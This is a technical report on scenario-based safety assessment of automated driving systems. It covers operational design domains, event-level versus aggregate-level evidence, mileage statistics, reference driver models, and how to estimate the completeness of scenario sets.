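# From Single Driving Scenarios to a Whole Operational Domain: Generalisation and Traceability in Automated Driving Safety

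## Automated driving, operational domains and scenarios

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving a road vehicle, with no human driving. The legal definition in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) adds that the system must do this "on a sustained basis" and within a specific set of conditions. Engineers call the job itself the dynamic driving task. It includes steering, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other people, and it leaves out the choice of destination and route. (That wording dates from 2022. The European Commission (2026) has since amended the regulation and adapted several definitions.)

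The engineering society SAE sorts driving automation into numbered levels, and the important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues (2020) explain in their *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles* that the driver must monitor the system at all times at Levels 1 and 2, while responsibility passes to the vehicle from Level 3 upwards. A lane-keeping assistant or an emergency brake is therefore not an ADS, because the driver still has to watch the road. From Level 3, a developer can no longer count on an attentive person to catch every mistake.

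The operational design domain (ODD) is the developers' description of the conditions they build an ADS for. For a robotaxi service, it might list the streets of one mapped district, speed limits up to 50 km/h, any hour of the day, and dry weather or light rain but no snow. The operational domain is the set of conditions the deployed vehicles actually encounter. The *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper* (2024), from a German research project that Bosch and BMW coordinated, distinguishes the two and calls for scenarios that cover both.

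The conditions described in an operational design domain (ODD) can differ from those a vehicle meets on the road. An ODD usually lists permitted conditions without their frequencies, so a street beside a school and a street beside a warehouse can both satisfy it, even though children run into the road much more often near the school. Conditions can also change during a trip, for example when fog forms. Over longer periods, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, mention new kinds of vehicle, new traffic rules, and human drivers who change their habits in response to automated cars. A set of scenarios that was complete when engineers compiled it may therefore be incomplete by the time the vehicle is deployed.

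### Scenes and scenarios

In an invented example, a car drives along a residential street past a row of parked vehicles. A pedestrian standing between two of them, hidden behind a van, steps out into the road.

A scene is a snapshot of the road, the objects and people on it, and the relations among them at one instant. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, with the actions and events that link them. In this example, the main event is the pedestrian's step into the road, and the main action is whatever the car does in response. Scenarios have no agreed length, though Riedmaier and colleagues put the typical one at around ten seconds.

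People describe scenarios at several levels of detail. The two sentences about the van and the pedestrian are a functional scenario, meaning a description in ordinary language. Engineers then choose the quantities that matter and give each a range of values, which produces a logical scenario. This is the commonest form of a scenario class, a set of similar scenarios that share one pattern. Once every quantity has a single value, the engineers have a concrete scenario, which they can run as a test. With illustrative numbers:

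| Parameter | Scenario class | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 20 to 50 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Gap between the car and the parked row | 0.5 to 2 m | 1 m |
| Distance to the pedestrian when they come into view | 5 to 40 m | 20 m |
| Walking speed of the pedestrian | 0.8 to 2.5 m/s | 1.2 m/s |

Four parameters are very few to describe a driving scenario. The survey by Riedmaier and colleagues uses a model that sorts parameters into five layers: the road, the traffic infrastructure, temporary changes to either, objects, and the environment. The table omits street width, roadworks, the van's height, and low sun. Even so, ten values for each of its four parameters would already produce 10,000 concrete scenarios.

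Small changes within a class can matter a lot. Suppose the car starts braking half a second after the pedestrian comes into view, then slows by 7 m/s every second. At 40 km/h, it covers about 5.6 m before braking and 8.8 m while braking, so it stops with more than 5 m to spare. At 50 km/h, with everything else the same, it needs almost 21 m to stop and reaches the pedestrian's path still moving at about 11 km/h.

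Even when the parameters are fixed, how the scenario ends depends on how the ADS drives. A cautious system might slow down beside the row of parked vehicles before anyone appears. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* that people have used "concrete scenario" both for the starting conditions of a test and for the full record of what happened in it. In this report, the term means the starting conditions and the planned behaviour of everyone except the ADS. A test case is a scenario plus a criterion for passing or failing, such as "the car does not touch the pedestrian".

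The European Commission's regulation also sorts scenarios by what goes wrong in them. If the car passes the row of parked vehicles and nobody steps out, the scenario is nominal, meaning ordinary and non-critical. If low sun dazzles the cameras as the pedestrian steps out and the ADS has to make an emergency stop, the scenario is critical. If a sensor breaks as the car passes the row, it is a failure scenario.

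### From hazard to safety case

Safety engineers define harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) uses a pedestrian example to show how a hazard leads to harm. A collision with a pedestrian is possible wherever cars and people share a road, but without a concrete situation the hazard stays latent. It becomes a hazardous event when the vehicle behaves dangerously, for example by failing to slow down, and a pedestrian is nearby. If nothing averts the collision, harm follows.

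The dangerous behaviour can have different causes. Electronics may fail, which is the traditional subject of functional safety and of the standard ISO 26262. Or every component may work as intended but the design may still be inadequate, a problem that ISO 21448 covers. In the parked-vehicle example, the specification would have a gap if the developer had never required the car to slow down beside tall vans. If the requirement existed but the perception software recognised the pedestrian half a second too late, the problem would be inadequate performance.

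Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Nolte and colleagues break the probability down into three factors: how often the source of the hazard appears, how long the vehicle operates where somebody could get hurt, and how likely a hazardous event is to remain controllable. A weakness in recognising people behind vans therefore carries more risk on streets full of parked vans than on a motorway, even though the software is identical. Quantifying the risk requires information about the streets as well as the car.

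Residual risk is the risk that remains after safety measures have been applied. It will not be zero for a vehicle in open traffic, because developers cannot foresee every situation and some precautions would make the vehicle impractical. A car that passed every parked vehicle at walking pace would injure very few people but would be of little use as transport. The automotive standards therefore define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning that society accepts the level of residual risk.

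That definition is usable only with an acceptance criterion, a stated test of whether the residual risk is acceptable. Under the European Commission's 2022 text, a risk is unreasonable if the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, uses a competent and careful human driver as the comparison. This second standard is presumably stricter, since many people don't drive competently and carefully. Nolte and colleagues observe that both documents define "unreasonable" but not "risk". Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, add another common criterion, the positive risk balance, under which the automated vehicle should carry less risk of injury and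 death than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. They also say that quantifying "competent and careful" for a large variety of scenarios would take much more work than researchers have done so far.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The developer sets out the hazards, the measures against them and the test results, and argues that the residual risk meets the acceptance criterion throughout the ODD.

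On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The regulation rests on a safety case and a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley noted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that a companion text, then still in draft, prescribes no single performance metric. The regulation takes effect only from a date specified in its text, and only for countries that have not objected or opted out, under the procedure in the United Nations' July notice to governments (2026).

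### Why developers turned to scenarios

The most direct way to measure a vehicle's safety would be to drive it a great deal and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much driving that would take. Their benchmark was the fatality rate for human drivers in 2013, when 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven.

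Assume the best possible outcome, a test programme with no fatal crash at all. Let $F$ be the probability of a fatal failure in any one mile. A system with that failure rate gets through $n$ miles without one with probability $(1-F)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than $F$, the developer needs so many clean miles that a system failing at rate $F$ would manage them only 5% of the time:

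$$(1-F)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

If $F$ is 1.09 per 100 million miles, $n$ is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

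The 275 million miles is a lower bound. By the same calculation, a single fatal failure would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the system is 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion. More common events require far fewer miles, and 3.9 million miles without a reported injury are enough for the benchmark injury rate. The argument therefore applies mainly to deaths and to what a developer can show before launch. It also reflects the time when the report was written, since some fleets have grown far beyond the report's assumptions.

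Software updates make the problem worse. Neurohr and Möhlmann (2022), in *Scenario-based Verification and Validation of Automated Transportation Systems*, note that, without further arguments, a developer would have to drive the test distance again for every new or slightly modified system. For example, if the developer changes how the car recognises pedestrians, the distance driven before the change cannot simply be counted as statistical evidence for the new version.

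The phrase "without further arguments" matters there. In the December 2025 post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher on a system-safety mailing list accepted that the assumption of nothing changing is normally wrong, but still found the calculation useful for exposing claims that rest on far too little evidence. The researcher also objected to treating the miles as the only evidence. Nobody puts a vehicle on the road without first taking precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence developers already had. This seems right to me as a criticism of the 2016 framing, but it means relying more on the earlier evidence, which developers still have to obtain.

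Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers needed other methods to supplement road driving, and listed scenario testing among them. Scenario testing saves effort because most driving is uneventful. Riedmaier and colleagues describe how it omits long, uneventful stretches of motorway and easy encounters, such as a faster car merging far ahead. In simulation, engineers can make the hidden pedestrian step out thousands of times in an afternoon without endangering anyone, and repeat the whole set after each software update.

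The older practice of running a few fixed tests on each driver assistance function does not carry over well to automated driving. An emergency braking system performs one function, so engineers can specify and check it. Riedmaier and colleagues argue that nobody can define what an ADS must do in every conceivable situation, and that a small standard set of tests would tempt manufacturers to tune their systems to it.

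A mileage count, if it were feasible, would give a rate for the domain directly, because the vehicles would meet each situation about as often as it occurs there. Scenario testing leaves out the uneventful miles, so engineers lose those frequencies and have to recover them from another source. They also have to choose a finite number of scenarios from practically infinitely many. Riedmaier and colleagues name the step from assessing a single scenario to making a statistical statement about overall safety as one of the key challenges of scenario testing.

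In the parked-vehicle example, with the pedestrian 20 m away, the car stopped in time at 40 km/h but not at 50 km/h. Neither result covers a wet road, a running child or a junction on the other side of the district, but the safety case has to cover all of them. The developer therefore has to work out what a finding in one scenario shows about the whole domain.

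## Event-level and aggregate-level reasoning

Engineers can assess the car's stop at 40 km/h in two ways. They can examine the stop itself, asking when the car braked and whether a good driver would have slowed down sooner. Or they can add it to a count of thousands of similar encounters and work out how often the car fails to stop. Waymo, a robotaxi company, calls the first event-level reasoning and the second aggregate-level reasoning.

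*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) distinguishes event-level from aggregate-level reasoning by what an acceptance criterion allows people to do. Some criteria enable event-level reasoning, in which people judge a specific instance of behaviour in a situation, as in a case study. Others allow only aggregate-level reasoning, which uses quantities such as rates of occurrence with confidence intervals. Because of the word "only", a criterion that lets engineers judge single cases counts as event-level even if they later add the cases up. A criterion counts as aggregate-level when it yields a total but no information about the individual cases, for example because engineers extrapolated the total from limited data.

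Level of aggregation is one of five dimensions in the paper's framework for judging driving behaviour. The other four are:

- severity potential, meaning how bad the harm could be
- conflict role, meaning whether the ADS starts a conflict with a surprising action or responds to somebody else's
- behavioural capability, which covers obeying traffic rules, avoiding conflicts and avoiding collisions
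- functionality status, meaning whether the system is working normally or in a degraded state

A criterion about braking for the pedestrian who steps out from behind the van concerns a potentially severe injury, the responder role, collision avoidance and a system in working order. A criterion about slowing down beside the van before anyone appears concerns conflict avoidance rather than collision avoidance. A developer could apply either criterion to one encounter or to a year of them, so neither description fixes the level of aggregation. Developers can use the framework to find gaps by placing their criteria in the five-dimensional space and looking for regions that none of them covers.

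### Two levels that can disagree

The distinction grew out of an argument about how safe is safe enough. One common criterion, the positive risk balance against human driving, compares totals. So does GAMAB (from the French for "overall at least as good"), which Op den Camp and de Gelder also mention and which compares a new system with existing ones. The standard definition of safety is the absence of unreasonable risk. It does not refer to totals, and it is not obvious that a favourable total satisfies it.

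Francesca Favarò, the first author of Waymo's safety case paper, addressed this question in *Exploring the Relationship Between "Positive Risk Balance" and "Absence of Unreasonable Risk"* (2021). Kusano, Beatty and colleagues cite that paper in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) when they discuss the tension between aggregate approaches and those that demand reasonable performance in each event. They credit Favarò with recognising that parties may interpret the value and sufficiency of aggregate approaches differently. Two people can therefore accept the same crash statistics and still disagree about whether the car is safe. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists several complications for a simple "better than a human driver" test, including negligence and the transfer of risk. For example, total deaths could fall while pedestrian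 deaths rose.

The 2023 safety case paper uses a two-by-two matrix to illustrate the benefit of balancing the two levels. The result at each level is either acceptable or unacceptable. The two combinations in which the levels agree are easy to deal with, but the mixed ones are harder.

Suppose a fleet injures half as many people per mile as human drivers do, but its cars pass rows of parked vans beside a school at 50 km/h without slowing. This behaviour is reckless despite the fleet's good overall injury rate. In *Interpreting Safety Outcomes*, Favaro, Victor and colleagues (2023) use the matrix to warn about such cases, where putting too much weight on aggregate indicators conceals undesirable risk in particular events or scenarios.

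Conversely, each event can look acceptable when the overall collision rate is not. Suppose the cars brake hard whenever a pedestrian near the kerb might step out. Each stop looks defensible to a reviewer, and in each resulting collision the driver behind was following too closely. The fleet could still have three times as many rear-end collisions as human drivers, and nobody would discover that by reviewing the collisions one at a time.

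### Three meanings of "event"

Waymo's papers use "event" loosely, and the word can mean at least three different things. The 2023 definition refers to a specific instance of behaviour, while *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) refers to "single events/scenarios".

An event is a single occurrence on the road. For example, one afternoon a car passes a van at 40 km/h, a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead, and the car stops with 5 m to spare. The car's sensors recorded the conditions only partially.

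Engineers can rerun a concrete scenario on every new version of the software. Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo most often builds such tests by recording sensor data on a closed track and replaying it in simulation, sometimes after changing another road user's speed or position to make the conflict more urgent.

People also use "event" for a scenario class, such as "pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle". They can observe or run only individual scenarios sampled from the class, not the class itself.

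A verdict on one of these does not settle the others. The car might have stopped in time on the road only because the pedestrian hesitated on seeing it, so it could fail a test in which the pedestrian keeps walking. Passing the test at 40 km/h does not establish that the car passes across the class, because the same car hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h. And a favourable verdict on the class, perhaps because the car stops in nearly every variant, does not make it acceptable that the car once drove past a school too fast to stop.

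Failures do not automatically generalise either. A collision on the road might come from a broken brake line, which is weak evidence of how the software handles hidden pedestrians. A failed test at 50 km/h might involve a combination of speed and distance that never occurs on the streets where the car operates.

### Two ways to state a test objective

The same division appears in the international standard ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022). The standard defines a safety test objective as a safety property of the ADS that a set of tests should show. Kusano and colleagues quote two ways of stating such an objective from the draft standard.

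Option (a) limits how often the ADS may show a measurable behaviour. In the draft's example, hazardous behaviour shall occur less than once in a given number of hours within the operational domain. For the street of parked vehicles, this behaviour might be passing a tall van too fast to stop for somebody stepping out, and the limit might be once per 1,000 hours.

Option (b) is a reference driver model, which represents a competent human driver whose performance the ADS must match in certain scenarios. In the draft's example, the ADS must be able to prevent any accident that, according to the model, a competent and careful human driver could prevent.

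Waymo's own model, NIEON, represents a driver who is "non-impaired" with "eyes on conflict". Its response times come from data on human drivers who were watching the road when a conflict began. The model can brake alone or brake while steering left or right, and the engineers keep whichever result is best. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no real driver performs at this level, since everyone looks away sometimes. In reconstructions of real fatal collisions, the model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when placed in the responder role.

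The details of such a model can determine whether the ADS passes or fails an event. In the failed stop from 50 km/h, the car reaches the pedestrian's path at about 11 km/h. Suppose an invented reference driver brakes just as hard but takes 0.8 seconds to react instead of 0.5. If this driver also starts at 50 km/h, they reach the same point at about 30 km/h, so the collision was not preventable by that standard and the ADS passes. If the driver would have slowed to 40 km/h beside the van, they stop after about 18 m, before the pedestrian's path, and the ADS fails. Event-level reasoning therefore requires deciding when the event begins.

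Kusano and colleagues suggest that option (a) allows statistical reasoning about aggregate performance, which a developer needs to decide whether the overall residual risk is acceptable. Option (b) allows event-level reasoning, which ensures that no single scenario contributes unreasonably to that risk. They qualify this pairing with "one could argue", which is sensible because each option contains some of the other.

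To count hazardous behaviours per hour, somebody first has to decide which behaviours were hazardous, and that is a judgement about events. In the other direction, Kusano and colleagues say that beating the reference model in every variation of every scenario is not feasible, partly because the model gets the best of three manoeuvres while a human driver has to commit to one. Waymo therefore makes the comparison over groups of related scenarios. The draft's wording also allows a developer to use both options together, as Waymo does. (The published standard applies to limited-access highways. Waymo borrowed the idea for dense city streets, where there are many more kinds of encounter.)

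### A pass rate, a fatal crash and a near miss

Much of the evidence developers use is harder to classify as event-level or aggregate-level than a case study or a national crash rate is.

Consider a pass rate over 1,000 variants of the parked-vehicle scenario. Keep the pedestrian at 20 m and vary only the car's speed. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², a car travelling at $v$ metres per second stops in time if

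$$0.5v + \frac{v^2}{14} \le 20$$

The car can stop from any speed up to about 48.9 km/h. If the engineers spread the 1,000 speeds evenly between 20 and 50 km/h, it passes about 965 of the tests. If they concentrate them in the difficult range between 45 and 50 km/h, the same car in the same scenario class passes about 790.

The pass rate resembles aggregate evidence because it is a proportion computed over many runs, but it is a rate for the road only if the engineers chose the speeds to match how often they occur there. Waymo's testing does not attempt this. Kusano and colleagues attach no frequency weights to their scenarios, say that they are not trying to estimate an overall crash rate, and avoid oversampling scenarios where the reference driver would pass easily or could not avoid a collision. Under the 2023 definition, the test still enables event-level reasoning as long as the engineers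 keep the individual results and not just the figure of 96.5%. They can then open the 35 failures from the first set and find that all of them happened above 48.9 km/h.

A single fatal crash causes the opposite difficulty, because it is an event that people also use as a statistic. Suppose a fleet has driven 10 million miles when one of its cars kills somebody. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have about a 10% chance of at least one death over that distance. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of one runs from roughly 0.25 to 56 deaths per 100 million miles. The crash is therefore very weak aggregate evidence, since the fleet could be four times safer than human drivers or fifty times more dangerous.

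Examining a single collision as an event could show whether the system has a defect. If the car's logs show that it detected the pedestrian in clear daylight but classified them as a shadow, the developer has found a serious defect without needing a collision rate. The developer may find no defect if the logs show that another driver ran a red light at high speed and left no room to avoid the collision. The 2025 Waymo paper reports that single events have blocked entire deployments or restricted active ones.

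With minor collisions, the problem is instead the unreliable human rate used for comparison. Favaro and colleagues report 20 contacts in Waymo's first million miles without a human specialist on board, none with a reported injury, which is enough to estimate the fleet's rate of minor contacts fairly well. However, they cite an estimate that about 60% of crashes with only property damage and 24% of crashes with injuries never reach American police records. The records are better for severe crashes, but the fleet has had too few of them. Favaro and colleagues call this trade-off the "credibility paradox".

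The near miss is the strangest of the three cases. During much of Waymo's testing, a trained specialist sat in the car and could take over. After a takeover, engineers simulated what would probably have happened without it, and if the simulated car touched something, they recorded a contact. Waymo's 2020 data covered more than six million miles and contained 47 contacts, 18 on the road and 29 only in simulation.

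Each of those 29 begins as an occurrence on the road and becomes something like a concrete scenario when the specialist takes the wheel. Engineers can study it as an event, but they are partly studying their own model of how the car and everyone around it would have behaved. They can also count it in a rate. Waymo's 2025 criterion for predicted collision risk combines observed collisions with re-simulated collisions and near collisions. In the 2020 data, including the simulated contacts makes the rate 2.6 times as high as it would be with the real ones alone. The accuracy of that total therefore depends on 29 separate judgements about events that never happened.

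A similar "what if" question can apply to severity. Favaro and colleagues describe searching minor incidents for those that could have caused serious injury under different circumstances. Light contact with a cyclist at a junction deserves much more attention than light contact in a car park, though both count equally in a simple tally.

### A scale of aggregation

These cases are awkward because event-level and aggregate-level reasoning are the ends of a scale. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge in a note to the safety case paper that dimensions other than severity may also be continuous, and explain that they divided them into categories to keep the presentation simple. Kusano and colleagues likewise refer to higher and lower levels of aggregation, from all collision scenarios down to particular kinds of collision or road user.

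Each step up the scale averages over something that was visible on the step below:

| What people judge | Parked-vehicle example | What the figure no longer shows |
|---|---|---|
| One occurrence on the road | One stop on one afternoon | Nothing has been averaged |
| One concrete scenario, run repeatedly | Share of 100 runs at 40 km/h in which the car stops | Variation between runs, such as sensor noise |
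| One scenario class | Share of 1,000 variants in which the car stops | Which speeds and distances cause failures |
| One scenario group | Score over all pedestrian scenarios | Which kind of encounter causes failures |
| The whole fleet | Injuries per million miles | Which situations cause the injuries |

Even the second row is a small aggregate. Kusano and colleagues note that perception noise can affect how a system performs in urgent scenarios, so a developer who runs the "same" test 100 times may get more than one outcome.

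The label on a piece of evidence can hide its position on this scale. *Carefully managing risk as we scale*, a set of Waymo slides by Victor, presents an 85% reduction in injury-causing crash rates as aggregate-level evidence and a comparison with the NIEON driver model as event-level evidence. The comparison starts from individual reconstructed crashes, but the statement that Waymo's system "outperforms" the model summarises results across those crashes. A reader who wants to know about a particular crash has to go back to its reconstruction.

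A finding high on the scale may also apply only narrowly. The pass rate over 1,000 variants averages many results, but all of them are about one pedestrian at one distance in a simulator. A single crash investigation, at the bottom of the scale, might uncover a perception fault that affects the car on every street in the district.

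## When findings from scenarios hold for the whole operational domain

A single failure in a fair test refutes the claim that the car never hits a pedestrian, but no finite number of passed tests can prove it, because the claim covers an unlimited number of situations. If the car hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h, the claim is false however many other tests the car passes. A test in which it stops at 40 km/h shows little about whether it would stop in other situations.

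Developers rarely claim absolute safety, because the standard definition of safety allows some residual risk. A failure therefore proves that a hazard exists but not that the risk is unreasonable, since the situation may be extremely rare or the harm slight. Passed tests can put an upper limit on how common failures are, but only if the developer makes several assumptions beyond the test results.

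### A hazard that needs little generalisation

In remote driving, a person at an operator station drives the car over a radio link. If the link fails, many current designs brake the car to an immediate stop. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) examines how this braking affects the driver behind. A remotely driven car may have no ADS, but the same question arises for any vehicle that stops in its lane after a failure.

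The simulations started from scenes in drone recordings of a straight urban road with a 50 km/h limit. Each recorded frame of a pair of vehicles in which one was clearly following the other became a start scene. Pairs with a cyclist or pedestrian alongside or between them were excluded, which left about 186,000 start scenes. In every simulation, the leading car lost its connection at the start and braked at 3.41 m/s², a compromise between ordinary and emergency braking. A milder version used half that rate.

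The following driver reacted after a fixed delay and then braked according to one of two models. The simpler model brakes at a constant 3.41 m/s². The other, the intelligent driver model, keeps adjusting its braking to the gap and the speed difference. The table gives the share of start scenes that ended in a collision:

| Reaction time | Full braking, constant model | Full braking, intelligent driver model | Half braking, constant model | Half braking, intelligent driver model |
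|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8.1% | 8.7% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1.5 s | 27.4% | 46.7% | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| 2.0 s | 49.0% | 73.1% | 19.1% | 35.0% |
| 2.5 s | 65.1% | 86.1% | 37.4% | 82.6% |

The reaction times of 2 and 2.5 seconds come from earlier literature, but both seem meant to cover nearly all drivers rather than describe a typical one.

Simple arithmetic explains the high rates. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the rear car needs a gap of at least its speed times its driver's reaction time, because it covers that distance before it starts to brake. The strength of the braking cancels out. The 49% at 2 seconds therefore corresponds roughly to the share of start scenes in which a driver was following less than 2 seconds behind. As expected, the result hardly changed when Brettin and colleagues let both cars brake much harder, at 6.5 m/s². With a 1-second reaction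 and the intelligent driver model, the rate was 10.3% instead of 8.7%.

The simulation results lead almost directly to the conclusion that braking to a standstill can cause rear-end collisions at the following distances people ordinarily keep. This conclusion requires no claim about other roads, and the simulation only has to be realistic enough that some of the collisions would also happen in real traffic. That is enough to put the hazard on the developer's list and require the safety case to address it.

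The start scenes come from one stretch of road and many are near-duplicates, so it does not follow that half of all lost connections end in a crash. If a driver tailgates for several seconds, every frame counts as a separate scene. With a reaction time of zero, all 63 colliding scenes came from a single pair of vehicles. Brettin and colleagues say that the rate is a share of start scenes and not a crash frequency, which would also depend on how often the link fails and how often somebody is following closely. The simulation also had nothing ahead of the car, so it cannot show whether half braking is safer overall. Half braking reduces rear-end collisions, but the car takes longer to stop and might hit something in front of it.

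In one place, they even suggest that the risk balance of such vehicles could be negative, since human drivers rarely brake this hard for no visible reason and the collisions would be additional ones. That reasoning about the collisions seems right, but the conclusion does not follow from it, because the balance also depends on all the crashes that remote driving might prevent or cause in other ways.

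### From passed scenarios to a safe domain

Suppose instead that a developer has run many scenarios and the system passed nearly all of them. To conclude that the risk is acceptable across the operational domain, the developer needs five premises:

1. The scenario classes include every situation that matters.
2. The tested cases stand for the untested ones in their class.
3. The developer knows the exposure, meaning how often vehicles meet each class.
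4. The test results match how the car would behave on the road.
5. The system and the domain stay as they were when the developer tested.

Neurohr and colleagues list sixteen considerations that need evidence before scenario testing can support a safety case, and most of them concern one of these five premises. The argument requires all five to be true. If a developer were 95% sure of each, and the doubts were independent, they would be only about 77% sure of all five. If any premise is false, the car may still be safe, but the tests no longer show that it is.

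### Situations missing from the list

Coverage, completeness and representativeness are easy to confuse when describing a scenario set. Coverage is the share of a defined set of situations that the analysed scenarios include. Completeness is whether that defined set includes every situation that matters. Representativeness is how closely the frequencies in the scenarios match those in the operational domain. A developer might define eight classes of situation and test all of them, for 100% coverage. The set would still be incomplete if it had no class for pedestrians hidden behind vans, and unrepresentative if half the tests took place at night but only a third of driving in the operational domain does.

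In *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) use "completeness" mainly for a single scenario description that contains everything needed to analyse it, and they contrast this depth with the breadth of coverage. They also cite work that applies the word to a whole system of classes, which is the sense that matters here. Their example of a relevant detail applies to both senses. If a system reacts differently depending on the colour of the car in front, a description without the colour is incomplete for that system, though it may be complete for another. Certifying a list of classes as complete therefore requires knowing something about the ADS.

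Developers get their classes from experts, recorded driving or both. Experts may overlook things and cannot work through all the combinations by hand. Neurohr and colleagues point out that developers who use recorded data assume that everything relevant is reflected in the recordings and that the recording locations were suitable.

Coverage is the easiest of the three properties to measure. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) arranges driving features, such as road type, weather, oncoming traffic and a crossing pedestrian, in a tree. A logical formula determines whether each feature is present in a recording, and each permitted combination of features is one class. Three independent yes-or-no features give $2^3 = 8$ classes, so a single recording covers one of the eight, or 12.5%.

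They tested this on 100 simulated drives of five minutes each, with random weather and up to 200 vehicles. They treated each vehicle in turn as the one under study, which gave 113,767 segments, or about 1,104 hours of driving. The first 12,233 segments covered all the classes based on static features such as roads and signs. The full set covered 48% of the classes that combine static features with the behaviour of other road users, and 26% of the classes in the full tree, where 3,702 classes were never observed.

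The same recordings can therefore support a coverage claim of 100% or 26%, depending on which features the engineers count. More driving of the same kind would raise the lower figure only slowly, because 15 of the 175 classes observed for the combination of static features and road users' behaviour accounted for about three quarters of the segments. Some of the missing classes may also be impossible, since Schallau and colleagues compute only an upper bound on the number of possible classes, so low coverage is hard to interpret without checking which classes are missing.

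A worse problem with high coverage is that the engineers who define the features also decide what there is to cover. In a tree with no feature for an obstructed view, a pedestrian crossing an empty street belongs to the same class as one stepping out from behind a van. Smaller decisions can also leave cases out. Schallau and colleagues count a pedestrian as crossing only within 10 metres ahead of the car in its lane, so they miss somebody who crosses 12 metres ahead and leaves the lane before the car comes within 10 metres.

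#### Estimating what nobody has seen

Software can group the recordings so that nobody has to write the features by hand. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 9,841 three-second scenarios from German motorways and used it to sort them into 64, 128 or 253 categories. They then treated completeness as a coupon-collector problem, the problem of working out how many packets a collector needs to buy to get every card in a set.

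For a single class, Kalra and Paddock's calculation for miles without a fatal crash applies again. If the class makes up a fraction $p$ of all scenarios, a developer needs about $3/p$ independent recordings to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once. A class that makes up one scenario in 1,000 needs about 3,000 recordings, and one in 100,000 needs about 300,000. Requiring every known category to turn up as well raises the number. Roßberg and colleagues calculated the following totals for 95% certainty:

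| Share of scenarios in the unseen class | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

The jump in the top row occurs because finer sorting creates known categories that are very rare. One would expect a figure of about 30,000 if the rarest category contained just one of the 9,841 training scenarios. By this calculation, the training set was large enough for 64 categories and an unseen class of one in 1,000, but far too small for 128 categories. A developer could make the data look complete by using fewer categories, but this would group dissimilar scenarios together.

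These totals are approximate because Roßberg and colleagues had to limit the number of simulations used to estimate them. They had also balanced their data so that staying in lane, changing left and changing right were about equally common. That is sensible for training a network, but the category frequencies therefore differ from those on the motorway.

The calculation also concerns one unseen class at a time. There might be 500 of them, each occurring once in 100,000 scenarios, and together they would make up 0.5% of what the car meets. An older method, the Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, addresses that total directly. Suppose a developer has recorded 10,000 scenarios, and 12 of them belong to classes that appear only once. Now imagine removing each recording in turn and asking whether its class occurs among the other 9,999. For 12 of them it does not, so in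 12 cases out of 10,000 the removed scenario would have been new. The chance that the next scenario belongs to a new class is therefore about

$$\frac{12}{10{,}000} = 0.12\%$$

At this rate, a car that meets 20 scenarios an hour would meet a new class about every 42 hours, and a fleet of 100 such cars would at first meet one more than twice an hour. Most of these would be harmless, such as somebody carrying a mattress across the road, but the estimate doesn't show which ones are dangerous. It also depends on how the developer sorts scenarios into classes. If the developer merged those 12 classes into larger ones, the estimate would fall to zero even though the roads had not changed.

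None of these methods can show that the list is complete, but the Good-Turing method can estimate how much is missing. The developer then has to argue that the system would cope with unfamiliar situations, perhaps because it follows general driving rules, such as never driving too fast to stop within the visible distance.

### Between two passed tests

Even a complete list of scenario classes leaves most situations untested. Putze, de Graaff and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* that a class usually contains infinitely many concrete scenarios, so each tested scenario has to represent similar ones that are not tested.

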